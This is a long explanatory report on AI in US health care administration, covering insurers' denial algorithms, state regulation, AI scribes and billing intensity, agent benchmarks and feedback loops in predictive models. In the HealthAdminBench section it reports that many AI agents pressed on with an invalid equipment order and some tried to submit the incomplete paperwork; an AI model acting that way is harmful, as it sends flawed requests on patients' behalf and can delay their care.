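The 95% is the share of appealed denials that insurers overturned. Somebody appealed about one denial in six, so the figure does not show what share of all denials were wrong. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley came close to reading it that way in a letter to Humana, published in the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*. They wrote that insurers had later overturned almost all of their initial denials.

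Suppose that every reversed denial was wrong and every denial upheld on appeal was right. If a is the share of denials appealed, r the share of those reversed and u the unknown share of unappealed denials that were also wrong, the overall share of wrong denials is:

E = a × r + (1 − a) × u

For skilled nursing admissions, the share of denials that were wrong is E = 0.18 × 0.95 + 0.82u, where u is the share of unappealed denials that were wrong. E is about 17% if none of the unappealed denials were wrong and about 99% if all of them were. For nH Predict, the alleged figures allow almost any value of E between 0.2% and nearly 100%. The "90% error rate" that people often quote from the suit is therefore based on very few denials.

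People who appeal denials probably differ from those who don't. A doctor may appeal only the strongest cases, in which case the reversal rate would overstate how often the other denials would be reversed. But a confused patient with no family nearby may have an excellent case and never appeal. A reversal does not always mean that the first reviewer was careless, since the hospital may have sent better records with the appeal.

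The best way to measure the error rate is to have independent reviewers recheck a random sample of denials, appealed or not. The inspector general did this in a 2022 report on denials from June 2019 and found that 13% of the denied prior authorization requests met Medicare's coverage rules. The sample covered all kinds of services, so it does not give a rate for nursing facilities, but it shows how much an error rate can differ from a reversal rate.

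When insurers reverse 95% of appealed denials, they are probably missing something in their first reviews that they find in the second. The rate was much lower for other kinds of post-acute care. The AHA, the hospitals' association, cites a companion study by the inspector general in which insurers reversed 43% of appealed denials for inpatient rehabilitation and 36% for long-term hospitals. Individual insurers' rates for rehabilitation ranged from 14% to 86%.

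Initial denial rates varied widely too. Humana denied 72% of requests for inpatient rehabilitation, while 16 smaller insurers denied an average of 41%. The inspector general could not tell why some companies denied so much more than others. Humana denied 13.5% of requests for skilled nursing facilities, up from 6.3% in 2022.

Even a successful appeal takes time. A patient who is ready to leave hospital may have to wait there for the decision, without the therapy that the facility would have provided.

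### Arkansas's formula for home care

Arkansas's Attendant Care programme pays for helpers for people with low incomes and profound physical disabilities. Nurses used to assess each person's needs and decided how many hours of help they would get. The state then adopted an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups. *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (Colin Lecher, The Verge, 2018) describes how an assessor asked a long list of questions, and the software used some of the answers to sort the person into a category with a set number of hours.

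nH Predict's forecast becomes a limit only if staff treat it as one. In Arkansas, the output was the limit. Lecher reported that Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours of help a week to 32.

Several people in the programme sued, alleging that the switch had cut their hours by an average of 43% and left them with too little help to meet their needs. That average covers only the plaintiffs, and others in the programme may have lost fewer hours or even gained some.

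An Arkansas court issued a temporary order against the new rule after finding that the plaintiffs were likely to win. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld that order in November 2017 in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. The suit challenged the rule's validity, and the decision did not settle whether the algorithm measured people's needs correctly.

The legal fight also exposed mistakes in the software. According to Lecher, it mishandled cerebral palsy and produced wrong results for hundreds of people, most of whom received too few hours. A vendor had also installed a version that did not account for diabetes. These errors are easier to fix than a badly chosen formula, but someone has to find them first, and a person who is told only that her hours have dropped cannot know whether the cause is a coding error or a policy.

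### Prior authorization comes to traditional Medicare

Medicare began testing AI for prior authorization in January 2026. The pilot, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model, covers 13 services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The government hired technology companies to run the reviews. It chose services it considers prone to fraud or misuse, and expects the pilot to save money and spare patients unsafe or unnecessary treatment.

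*Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Darius Tahir, 2026) describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma who for several years had driven two and a half hours to Oklahoma City every quarter for a back pain injection. When he arrived in February, he learned that he now needed approval first. He returned about a month later for the injection, which brought his driving to ten hours. His clinic then wanted him to come a third time to record how he felt, but he did not go.

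Doctors and patients in the pilot also criticized it to Tahir, and one called it "horrendous". These accounts show that the new step can delay care that a patient has had for years. They do not show how often this happens or how much of the trouble comes from AI. Any new approval rule, even one with only human reviewers, could have caused Curry's extra trips.

To judge the pilot, one would need to know how many requests each company received, what share it approved the first time, how long it took to decide and how many denials it later reversed. Even basic information about the tools is hard to get, and KFF reports that attempts to obtain it have ended up in court.

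### The rules on AI in coverage decisions

Medicare Advantage has the clearest federal rules. Under regulations from 2023 and guidance from 2024, a plan cannot decide that care is medically unnecessary by using an algorithm that ignores the patient's individual circumstances. A health care professional must review any denial on medical grounds. In 2024, the government also proposed rules on bias in these plans' AI, but the Trump administration did not finalize them. Medicaid's managed care regulations do not mention AI, but they require a person with appropriate expertise to make any decision to deny a service.

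A growing number of states have added their own requirements for insurers. The examples below come from KFF's review of state laws enacted by 28 April 2026.

| State | Example of a requirement |
|---|---|
| Illinois | Only a clinical peer may deny care as medically unnecessary; an automated process may not do so alone |
| Alabama | AI used in prior authorization must take account of the patient's clinical history and circumstances |
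| Utah | Insurers must tell the public, regulators, doctors and members that they use AI in utilization review |
| California | Insurers must periodically assess and revise their AI tools for accuracy |
| Texas | The insurance commissioner may inspect an automated decision system at any time |
| Washington | AI tools must not discriminate against members, directly or indirectly |

Almost all the state laws apply to decisions about medical necessity. They may not apply when an insurer refuses to pay for another reason, such as an exclusion in the plan. Patients can find it hard to tell these refusals apart because the bill is the same either way.

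State regulators have also used their existing powers. In 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which represents them, adopted a model bulletin on AI, and by early April 2026 at least 25 states had issued guidance based on it. The bulletin, which also covers tools bought from outside vendors, states that decisions made with AI must comply with existing insurance law, including the bans on unfair trade practices and illegal discrimination. It asks insurers for written policies and controls, and notes that regulators may request the results of their tests and audits. The guidance is relevant to many insurers, because 84% of the 93 that the association surveyed in 16 states used AI or machine learning in some part of their business.

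The biggest gap comes from the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), the federal law on employers' benefit plans. It generally exempts private employers' self-insured plans, in which the employer pays the claims itself, from state insurance law. Most workers with insurance through their jobs are in self-insured plans. In Illinois, for example, the state's clinical peer rule covers workers whose employer buys insurance, but very likely not those whose employer self-insures and hires an insurance company only to process claims, even if the same company uses the same software for both.

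These workers have some federal protection. ERISA requires a "full and fair" review of every claim, and employers have a duty to act in members' interest. But the Labor Department has not said what a full and fair review means when AI is involved, and members who have sued employers for breaching that duty have so far had little success.

The state rules may not last. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried and failed to ban state AI regulation for ten years. That July, the administration's AI Action Plan recommended withholding AI-related federal funds from states with "burdensome" rules. An executive order in December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In 2026 the administration asked Congress for national standards that would override "cumbersome" state AI laws but leave states free to enforce general laws against fraud and consumer harm.

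It is unclear which side of that line the insurance laws would fall on. Rules on utilization review are a traditional part of state insurance regulation, and many of the new laws extend them to AI. But a law that singles out AI tools for inspection is the sort of rule the administration objects to.

### Faster decisions and human signatures

Insurers have a reasonable case for automation. A person does not need to read every routine request, and immediate approval by software helps the patient, the doctor and the insurer. Software can also find things that people miss. When UnitedHealthcare tested its sorting model, reviewers worked faster and denied more requests, and the company concluded that they had found evidence against approval that the original reviewers had overlooked. Length-of-stay forecasts are useful too, because a coordinator who knows that a patient will probably go home in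 two weeks can arrange a home helper and order safety equipment in time.

Insurers can also point out that the government wants them to control spending, and that money spent on an unnecessary stay can't be used for anything else. When it wrote the 2023 rules, the Medicare agency called utilization management an important way to reduce inappropriate care.

Insurers save far less from faster reviews than from denials. In 2023, Medicare paid an average of $16,000 for a stay in a skilled nursing facility. If a reviewer's time costs $150 an hour, shortening a review by ten minutes saves $25, so denying one stay saves as much as shortening 640 reviews. In CVS's own figures, denials also saved far more than automatic approvals. An insurer that adopts software to speed up approvals therefore still has a strong financial reason to use it to find more requests to deny.

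Lawmakers have mostly responded by requiring that a human make any decision to deny care. This prevents a program from refusing care without a clinician seeing the case. How many decisions it changes depends on how much time reviewers have, what information they see and what happens to them when they disagree with the software.

A lawsuit against Cigna concerns how long its doctors spent reviewing claims with a system called PxDx. According to the complaint, as Potter describes it, the system let doctors deny claims in batches at about one per second. ProPublica reported in 2023 that they had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. At that rate, all of those denials would have taken about 100 hours of doctors' time. Cigna has defended the system as a simple way to match billing codes and speed up payment for routine care. The reviews came after treatment,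 so a wrong denial left the patient with a bill rather than without care. The case is still in court, but if the figures are right, a doctor's signature on one of those denials does not show that the doctor examined the claim.

The federal Labor Department made a similar allegation against a large company that processes claims for employers' plans. It said the company automatically denied claims in bulk without checking whether each patient had needed the care. The company agreed to a settlement that created a fund to compensate members.

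Giving reviewers more time would not solve the problem if the software influences what they notice. In UnitedHealthcare's test, clinicians still made every denial, but they denied more requests when they used the model. The company's explanation may well be correct, but a tool that is better at pointing out reasons to deny than reasons to approve would produce the same result. To find out which explanation is right, independent doctors would have to read the full records of a sample of cases without knowing what the tool had highlighted.

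Reviewers may also be discouraged from disagreeing with the software. Potter reports that naviHealth's staff risked discipline for straying from the forecast. If so, their freedom to use their own judgment was limited in practice. The Senate report recommended that Medicare expand its rules to keep predictive tools from having undue influence on reviewers. It warned that staff may feel pressure to accept a recommendation without scrutiny, even when the software is allowed to approve requests but not deny them.

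An insurer could test the value of its human review fairly cheaply. It could hide the software's output from a randomly chosen half of its reviewers, then compare the two groups' denial rates and accuracy. It could also slip in some cases in which the software's recommendation is known to be wrong and count how many the reviewers catch. A regulator with the power to inspect these systems, as in Texas, could ask for the results, along with the time spent on each denial and any targets reviewers must meet.

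## Billing, debt and software on both sides of a claim

After treating a patient, a clinic sends the insurer a claim. Software now affects how much clinics ask for, how much insurers pay and how hard hospitals pursue patients for the rest.

### How a visit becomes a billing code

A US claim uses standard codes for the patient's diagnoses and the services provided. Office visits also have a level, from 1 to 5 for existing patients. The level depends on how complex the doctor's decisions were or how long the visit took, and insurers pay more for higher levels.

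Traditionally, a doctor takes notes during the visit and completes them later. A medical coder then reads the record and picks the codes. GAO's *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), a briefing from the US Congress's auditors, describes two kinds of software that change this. An AI scribe records the conversation and drafts the note for the doctor to check. Coding software reads the finished record and suggests codes, and the newest versions can assign them without a human coder.

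Suppose a man with diabetes and high blood pressure sees his doctor, who reviews both conditions and renews both prescriptions. If the doctor writes the note from memory that evening and mentions only the diabetes, the note supports a level 3 billing code. An AI scribe's note would cover both conditions and support a level 4. Each code matches its note, but the clinic earns perhaps $30 more from the level 4 code for the same care. Healthcare Brew's *The benefits and hidden costs of AI scribes* gives doctors' reliance on memory as a reason scribes' notes lead to more codes.

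Scribes can also suggest codes that doctors would have left out, and save doctors time that they use to see more patients, according to Advisory Board (2026). Some products also search the whole chart for billable diagnoses that a doctor mentioned but never formally listed (HLTH, 2026). Of these effects, only the extra visits give patients more care.

Note-writing software can raise billing codes even without offering coding assistance. In an eight-week pilot of such a scribe at University of Toledo Health, the share of established patients' visits billed at level 4 rose from 41% to 45%, and the share at level 5 rose from 3% to 5%, according to Nabla's *What better documentation reveals about E/M coding*. Nabla sells the scribe, and the analysis only compared billing before and after clinicians started using it.

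### How much more clinics bill

In January 2026 the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), a nonprofit research group, brought together leaders from health systems, insurers, technology companies and federal agencies. Its resulting report, *Administrative AI* (2026), concludes that providers' AI is inflating medical spending by increasing billing intensity, meaning that they bill more visits and hospital stays at costlier levels. Caroline Pearson, PHTI's director, said that investors, insurers and even providers, who have a reason to deny it, all agreed in private that it was "quite clear scribes are increasing coding intensity".

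Estimates of the extra revenue vary widely. A study of more than 8,500 doctors at five academic medical centres put it at $167 or more a month per doctor, according to mHealth Spot's *AI scribes boost doctor income by at least $167 per month*. PHTI cites a health system that gained $1,004 a month per provider after level 4 visits by established patients rose 7% and level 5 visits rose 5%. The table converts these figures to yearly amounts and adds two others.

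| Source of the estimate | Extra revenue per clinician per year |
|---|---|
| Study at five academic centres (mHealth Spot) | at least $2,000 |
| Study at the University of California, San Francisco (Advisory Board) | about $3,000 |
| One health system using a scribe made by Suki (PHTI) | about $12,000 |
| A scribe vendor's marketing (HLTH) | about $13,000 |

The two lower figures are probably closer to what a typical clinic gains, because they come from academic studies, while the two higher ones come from material about vendors' own products. The academic studies may overlap, since the San Francisco centre took part in both. Doctors in the five-centre study also saw slightly more patients a week, so some of the money gained probably paid for additional care.

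Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* used insurance claims from six large health systems that had announced they were using AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at level 4 or 5 rose by 7 to 12 percentage points for established patients and by 13 to 20 points for new ones.

Much of that rise probably had other causes. The study had no comparison group, and scribes spread widely only near the end of the period. In 2021, new national rules put less weight on recording a patient's history and more on the difficulty of the decisions or the length of the visit. Billing levels were also rising elsewhere. Trilliant's earlier research found that the share of established patients' office visits billed at level 4 rose from 38.5% in 2018 to 45.0% in 2023.

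According to TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement*, Blue Health Intelligence, an analytics company linked to the Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers, attributes about $2.3 billion in additional spending to more aggressive coding that AI makes possible. The total includes $663 million for hospital stays and at least $1.67 billion for outpatient care. Medwave (2026), a billing company, cites a second study that found about $22 million in extra spending on maternity claims. Insurers have an interest in high estimates. HCC Buddy's *Coding intensity is climbing where AI documentation landed*, which appears to describe the same two analyses, notes that neither claims AI caused the change.

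### Fuller records or overcharging

Hospitals deny that they are overcharging. The AHA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) attributes higher codes to an ageing population, more chronic disease and changes in coding rules. It cites a standard measure of how sick hospital patients are, which rose by about 5% between 2019 and 2024. But that measure depends on the codes hospitals assign, so it can't show whether patients became sicker or hospitals recorded their illnesses more fully.

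Trilliant argues that fraud is unlikely because it would take a conspiracy between vendors or among doctors at unrelated health systems. It suggests that doctors used to bill too little because their notes were incomplete or they feared breaking the law on false claims. That explanation is plausible and fits the Toledo pilot. But overcharging would not need a conspiracy, because vendors that compete on how much revenue they bring in could each tune their software toward higher charges.

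HCC Buddy reports that in both insurance analyses, charts described sicker patients but the recorded treatment did not change to match. This could be a sign of overcharging, but fuller records would produce the same pattern. With fuller records, the man with diabetes and high blood pressure gets a second diagnosis on his claim and the same treatment as before. The trend also began before AI scribes. The health department's inspector general found that Medicare hospital stays billed at the highest severity level rose by almost 20% from fiscal year 2014 to 2019.

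Independent coders could test this directly by comparing recordings of visits with the codes that clinics billed. Trilliant writes that the evidence for such audits already exists, but GAO says some tools may not store recordings or transcripts. GAO also found few independent studies of accuracy, though one developer claims that its coding software is more than 95% accurate.

Even accurate coding can raise spending without improving care, because insurers set their prices when notes were less complete. One insurer's representative told PHTI's workshop that costs would "explode unless we bring prices down". But fuller records could also direct more money to clinics whose patients have complicated problems, and PHTI acknowledges that this might justify some of the increase.

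### How the contest works

Insurers have begun to respond with payment cuts, including what PHTI calls "across-the-board downcoding", or paying for a lower level than the clinic billed. Since October 2025, according to HCC Buddy, Cigna has automatically lowered many level 4 and 5 claims by one level unless the records clearly support the higher level. Other insurers compare each doctor's billing with that of colleagues who have similar patients.

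In a hypothetical example, two clinics each have 1,000 visits a year with the same insurer, which pays $100 for a level 3 visit and $130 for a level 4 visit. At first, each clinic bills 450 visits at level 4 and the rest at level 3. A scribe raises the number billed at level 4 to 550, and the insurer then lowers enough randomly chosen claims to bring its total spending back down.

| Stage | Paid to clinic A | Paid to clinic B | Insurer's total |
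|---|---|---|---|
| Neither clinic has a scribe | $113,500 | $113,500 | $227,000 |
| A buys a scribe | $116,500 | $113,500 | $230,000 |
| The insurer lowers 10% of level 4 claims | $114,850 | $112,150 | $227,000 |
| B buys a scribe | $114,850 | $114,850 | $229,700 |
| The insurer lowers 18% of level 4 claims | $113,500 | $113,500 | $227,000 |

Both clinics end up with the same income they started with, but they now pay for scribes, and the insurer pays for software to lower claims. Neither clinic can easily stop using its scribe. If a scribe costs $1,000 a year, a clinic that gave it up would save that amount but lose about $2,450 in payments, at least until the insurer adjusted again. In the third stage, A's gain of $1,350 equals B's loss.

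The actual outcome may be less clear, since PHTI says nobody yet knows how much the cuts will save. Several insurers have paused or dropped their downcoding policies after opposition from doctors and regulators, and legislators in Missouri and Indiana have introduced bills to restrict AI downcoding. Scribes also have benefits that the table leaves out. In one study cited by Trilliant, burnout among 263 clinicians fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe.

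The AHA objects that insurers often lower claims without reading the medical record, which forces hospitals into costly appeals. It adds that insurers want their members to look sick when the government pays more for sicker patients, but healthy when a hospital bills for their care. This charge has some support, since Medicare's payment advisers reported in 2025 that upcoding by insurers had contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to Medicare Advantage plans, many times the Blue Cross estimate for AI-assisted billing by providers.

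Patients pay part of this cost directly. In the example, a visit billed at level 4 instead of level 3 costs $30 more. A patient who owes 20% of each bill pays $6 of that, and one who has not yet met a deductible pays the full $30. Employers and workers pay through higher premiums, and taxpayers pay through Medicare and other public programmes.

Clinics without the software can lose income even if their billing has not changed. PHTI expects the clinics that go without it to be mostly smaller, rural and independent providers. The federal data it cites cover hospitals' use of predictive AI, not scribes, but GAO also warns that clinics with little money may not be able to afford the tools. One PHTI proposal would lower payments only for practices whose billing levels suddenly jump. That would protect clinic B, but it would also penalize a clinic whose billing rose because its old notes had been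 incomplete.

The same contest affects prior authorization, in which providers request approval before treatment. PHTI estimates that each round of a request costs the insurer $40 to $50 and the provider $20 to $30. If software halved those costs but tripled the number of rounds, the total cost would rise by half. Participants in PHTI's workshop described "bot wars", in which automated exchanges multiply the messages about each request. Pearson told Medical Economics (2026) that this can lead to more denials and appeals.

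Cooperation between payers and providers may work better. In a pilot with Cleveland Clinic, Optum's drug-benefit company reported 88% fewer appeals and 68% fewer denials for missing information when software handled authorization automatically. The figures are the company's own and cover only a narrow set of requests, but they suggest that both sides can save money by sharing the rules in advance.

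### Testing AI agents on the paperwork

Much of this work is still people copying information from one system to another. AI agents, which are language models that operate software on their own, could take it over if they were reliable enough. In *HealthAdminBench*, Bedi, Welch and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable such agents are, using a benchmark they designed after watching administrative staff for more than 100 hours.

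The Stanford-led team built four simulated websites: a health record system, two insurers' portals and a fax service. It then wrote 135 tasks with the help of health care administrators. Of these, 60 concern prior authorization, 60 denied claims and appeals, and 15 orders for medical equipment. The tasks contain 1,698 checkpoints, such as entering the right diagnosis code or attaching a document. An agent completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint.

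| Agent | All tasks | Prior authorization | Denials and appeals | Equipment orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 with Anthropic's computer-use tool | 36.3% | 38.3% | 25.0% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.4 with OpenAI's computer-use tool | 26.7% | 26.7% | 18.3% | 60.0% |

GPT-5.4 passed 82.8% of the checkpoints, the highest share of any agent. A task has about 12.6 checkpoints on average, so an agent that passed each one independently at that rate would complete only about 9% of tasks. GPT-5.4 completed more than that because its mistakes were concentrated in some of the tasks. By the same rough calculation, an agent would have to pass more than 99% of checkpoints to complete 90% of tasks.

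Agents often failed to go back for information they later needed, or lost facts they had not written down. Many also avoided downloading and uploading files, though the two agents in the table handled more than 90% of document checkpoints correctly. Those two had more trouble with clinical reasoning and final actions such as submitting a form.

*The $1 Trillion Problem AI Still Can't Yet Solve* (Handler, 2026) describes an order for a feeding pump that is invalid because the patient's required evaluation is more than six months old. The agents should have stopped and recorded the reason, but many continued, and some tried to send the incomplete paperwork. In a real hospital, this mistake could lead to a denial and leave the patient waiting for equipment.

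The scores depend on how researchers set up the test. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 14.8% of tasks using the team's standard software and screenshots alone, but 51.9% when it also got a structured description of each page, according to Steel.dev's *HealthAdminBench* (2026). With step-by-step instructions for each task, some agents completed more than 90%. Bedi and colleagues also trained an open model, Qwen 3.5, on 100 of the tasks, after which it completed 40% of the other 35, a gain of 23 percentage points. These results suggest that agents struggled mainly because they didn't know the procedures, which a hospital could partly fix by writing them down.

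Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, includes a newer run. Mythos 5 and the older Claude Opus 4.8 both completed 51.9% of tasks, by Steel.dev's count. Anthropic warns that the results are not directly comparable with the published leaderboard. It used its own version of the benchmark, gave the agents a guide to each portal, ran each model once and had Opus 4.8 grade the written answers. Anthropic has since released stronger models, so current agents may well do better than these scores suggest, but the health care sections of its July and September system cards cover other tests.

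A related benchmark, CHI-Bench, tests both sides of a claim. Its best agent completed 28% of tasks, according to *Claude, GPT, Gemini Agents Fail 72% of U.S. Healthcare Workflows*, a press release published by WBOC. The top score was 41% for reviewing requests, the insurer's side, and 29% for preparing prior authorization paperwork. When one agent submitted a request and another reviewed it, no task succeeded from start to finish.

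### Scores for payment and charity care

Once the insurer has paid its share, the hospital bills the patient for the rest. An uninsured patient may owe the whole amount. Some hospitals decide how to collect what patients owe using a propensity-to-pay score, which estimates how likely a patient is to pay. Experian Health's *How propensity-to-pay models help healthcare providers improve collections* describes a system that uses data on credit, behaviour and demographics to score patients from 1 (most likely to pay) to 5. Health Catalyst's *Resolving Uncompensated Care* describes a model that combines census, income and poverty data with a health system's own payment records.

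According to Relias Media's *Propensity to Pay Tool Gives Best Possible Options for Patient*, hospitals have used these payment scores to decide on down payments, payment plans, loans, discounts and charity care, which is free or discounted treatment for people who cannot afford their bills. A patient with a poor score could therefore have her bill cancelled at one hospital and be told to pay before treatment at another.

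Payment history is a weak proxy for ability to pay. One patient may refuse to pay because the bill is wrong, while another pays on time by skipping meals. A model trained on their records would rate the second patient as the better payer, although that patient needs help more. Finding patients who qualify for charity care requires a different training label, such as verified income and household size.

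Missing those patients can leave them with debt and damaged credit. Medical Xpress (2019) reported on a woman named Pintos, who said St. Joseph, a nonprofit hospital, never gave her a financial aid form though she asked for one. The hospital billed her $839 and sent the debt to a collection agency. She said this damaged her credit and raised the interest rate on her mortgage. The hospital denied putting up barriers to charity care, but its owner had agreed to more than $22 million in refunds and debt forgiveness to settle a state lawsuit over such practices.

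Federal law requires a nonprofit hospital to make a "reasonable effort" to find out whether a patient qualifies for financial help before it sues her, reports the debt to credit agencies or refuses her non-emergency care, according to AcademyHealth (2026). But the law sets no minimum standard for who qualifies. Twenty states and the District of Columbia set their own, according to another AcademyHealth brief (2026).

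Software could find patients who qualify for financial assistance but never apply. Undue Medical Debt (2026), a charity, recommends that hospitals use predictive tools to screen uninsured and underinsured patients for this assistance. Suppose 300 of a hospital's patients qualify and the software finds 200 of them. Those 200 get help without filling in a form. The other 100 are no worse off if staff still invite them to apply, but they could be sued over unpaid bills if the hospital treats the software's result as final.

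Hospitals and vendors mainly publicize financial results. Parkland, a public health system in Dallas, doubled its collections from self-paying patients, an increase of about $100,000 a month, according to Relias Media's *Double self-pay collections*. Parkland credited a payment score for part of the increase, but staff also offered discounts and payment plans. Experian advertises $15 million in recoveries at Weill Cornell Medicine. Neither figure shows how accurate the scores were, whether they worked equally well for different groups, or whether any patients went without care after a demand for payment.

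Patients' views probably depend on what the hospital does with the score. Many people who were uneasy about administrative models in the 2024 survey might object if a hospital used a score to ask for a deposit but welcome its use to cancel a bill, so a useful survey would ask about each use separately.

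## How decisions change the data that judge them

When a clinic retrains its no-show model each year, the latest attendance records partly reflect the clinic's own decisions, because it has been acting on the model's scores all year. Yet the clinic uses those records as if they showed how patients behave without its intervention.

Feedback loops like this arise in three main ways. In a self-fulfilling prediction, people act on the prediction, which helps cause the predicted event. With selective labels, a decision determines whose outcomes get recorded. Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less informative once people have a reason to improve their results on it.

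A bad proxy label, such as spending used as a measure of illness, does harm even before any decision has changed the data. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) treats proxy labels, selective labels and the effects of decisions on outcomes as separate problems. A hospital that fixes one may still have the others.

### A no-show loop, worked through

Suppose that 20% of a group's patients miss their visits at a clinic that does not overbook. The clinic then starts to double-book, more often for groups with higher no-show rates, and some patients who have a long wait in a crowded room stay away the next time. In this illustration, each round of overbooking adds half the previous rate to the 20% base:

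next rate = 20% + 0.5 × previous rate

The rate rises to 30%, then 35%, then 37.5%, and settles at 40%. At that point overbooking adds 20 points, which gives 40% again.

More generally, let b be the base rate and g the number of points that overbooking adds for each point of the previous rate. The rate r stops changing when r = b + g × r, so:

r = b / (1 − g)

The gap between the rate and this final value is multiplied by g each round. In the example, it shrinks from 20 points to 10, then 5, then 2.5. If g is 1, the rate rises by another 20 points every round, and if g is above 1, each rise is larger than the last. In both cases, the formula lets the rate grow without limit, but a real no-show rate cannot pass 100%. With a 20% base, it would climb toward 100% once g reached 0.8.

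Loops can also widen the gap between groups. With g at 0.5, groups whose rates start at 10% and 20% end at 20% and 40%. If the clinic double-books only patients whose predicted rate is above 15%, the first group stays at 10% while the second still climbs to 40%. Applying the same cut-off to everyone therefore turns a twofold difference into a fourfold one.

The value of 0.5 for g is invented. Samorani has warned that long waits may lead to more missed visits, but there seems to be no published measurement of the effect's strength, so this loop is still a hypothesis. If g were 0.05, the rate would settle at about 21% and the clinic would have little to worry about.

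Other loops move towards an extreme instead. In the earlier example of ten patients in a nursing facility, stopping payment at the forecast length cut the average paid stay from 16.6 days to 14.1. If the insurer used each new average as the limit for the next ten similar patients, the average would fall to about 12.8 days, then 11.9, and keep falling towards eight, the shortest stay any patient needed. There seems to be no public record of whether shortened stays affect any insurer's later forecasts.

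### Why a stable model can be a bad one

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave this subject its mathematical framework. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Let θ stand for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data that result when people act on that model. A model with settings θ* is performatively stable if:

θ* = the θ with the lowest average error on D(θ*)

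A model is stable when no other available model would predict better on the data that its use produces. Retraining on those data returns the same model. The no-show model that predicts 40% is stable.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if the measure of error is smooth and curves upwards around a single minimum, and if a small change in the model causes a small enough change in the data. The last condition serves the same purpose as keeping g below 1. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extended the result to a broad class of methods that learn continuously from new data.

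Stability saves the developer from having to keep updating the model, but it may be bad for patients. At 40%, the no-show model would pass a calibration check even though overbooking caused half of the missed visits. The check compares predictions with what happened under the clinic's current policy, so it cannot show that a different policy would have worked better.

*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives a medical example. A patient's risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with full treatment, and doctors treat more intensively when the risk score is higher. The score might settle at 30%, which leads to mild treatment that brings her risk to 30%. The score then looks right, even though fuller treatment would have helped her more.

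Choosing the model with the lowest error does not solve the problem. Perdomo and colleagues describe a biased coin whose bias grows with the prediction. With one choice of numbers, the coin lands heads 70% of the time if the prediction has no effect. The stable model correctly predicts 77%. But a model that predicts 90% has a lower average squared error, because it raises the chance of heads to 80%, and a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, call reducing error by predicting the existing pattern better "learning", and reducing it by changing the outcomes "steering".

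### When harm makes a model look more accurate

In medicine, a self-fulfilling prediction can harm patients while making the model look more accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer, so it treats only those a model predicts will live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy, even though their tumours respond best to it. They now die even sooner, and the model separates long survivors from short ones better than it did before.

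The usual measure of this ability is the AUC. For no-shows, it is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who misses a visit has a higher score than one who attends, with ties counting as half. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

The same thing could happen at a clinic. Suppose 1,000 patients have a no-show score of 10% and another 1,000 have a score of 40%, and that both scores are right at first. Phone calls cut no-shows among the high scorers by 39%, as in the trials described earlier. Double-booking raises their no-show rate to 50%, a figure invented for this example.

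| What the clinic does with high scorers | No-shows, low scorers | No-shows, high scorers | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 40% | 0.70 |
| Calls them | 10% | 24% | 0.62 |
| Double-books them, which puts some off | 10% | 50% | 0.74 |

A manager who watched only the AUC would drop the calls and keep the double-booking.

Calibration can mislead in a similar way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that if the same model is well calibrated both before and after people start acting on its predictions, then either the predictions changed no decisions or the changed decisions did not affect the outcome. If a model that predicts missed appointments is still perfectly calibrated after a year of reminder calls, that is therefore a sign that the calls are not working.

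These proofs cover a deliberately simple case, with one yes-or-no fact about each patient and a past policy of treating everyone or no one. The team also ran simulations in which harmful models kept a good AUC without any extreme treatment effects. These results show that a good AUC does not prove that a model is safe, but they do not show how often real models cause this kind of harm.

*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* points out that a prediction can also prevent learning without changing the outcome. If an insurer stops paying on the forecast day, as in the 2019 nursing facility case, the record shows a paid stay of the predicted length whether or not the patient was ready to leave.

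### What retraining does in simulations

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, used the records of about 31,000 intensive care stays to simulate repeatedly retraining a model that predicted which patients would die. When the model wrongly predicted a death, the simulated doctors gave the patient palliative care, which eases symptoms without trying to cure, and the patient died. The patient's record then showed a correct prediction, and the next version of the model learned from it.

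With each update, the model wrongly predicted death for more of the patients who would have lived. In one experiment, the AUC stayed steady because the model still ranked patients in roughly the same order. In another, a model that was never updated did better than one retrained on the corrupted records. The damage was much smaller when doctors followed the model only part of the time. Adam and colleagues call their study a worst-case analysis, and in a real hospital many such errors would not be fatal.

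Two years later, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, found that simpler models and models that started with fewer false alarms tended to deteriorate more slowly. They also pointed out that silent trials, a common safety check in which a hospital runs a model without showing its predictions to staff, cannot reveal a feedback loop because nobody acts on the predictions.

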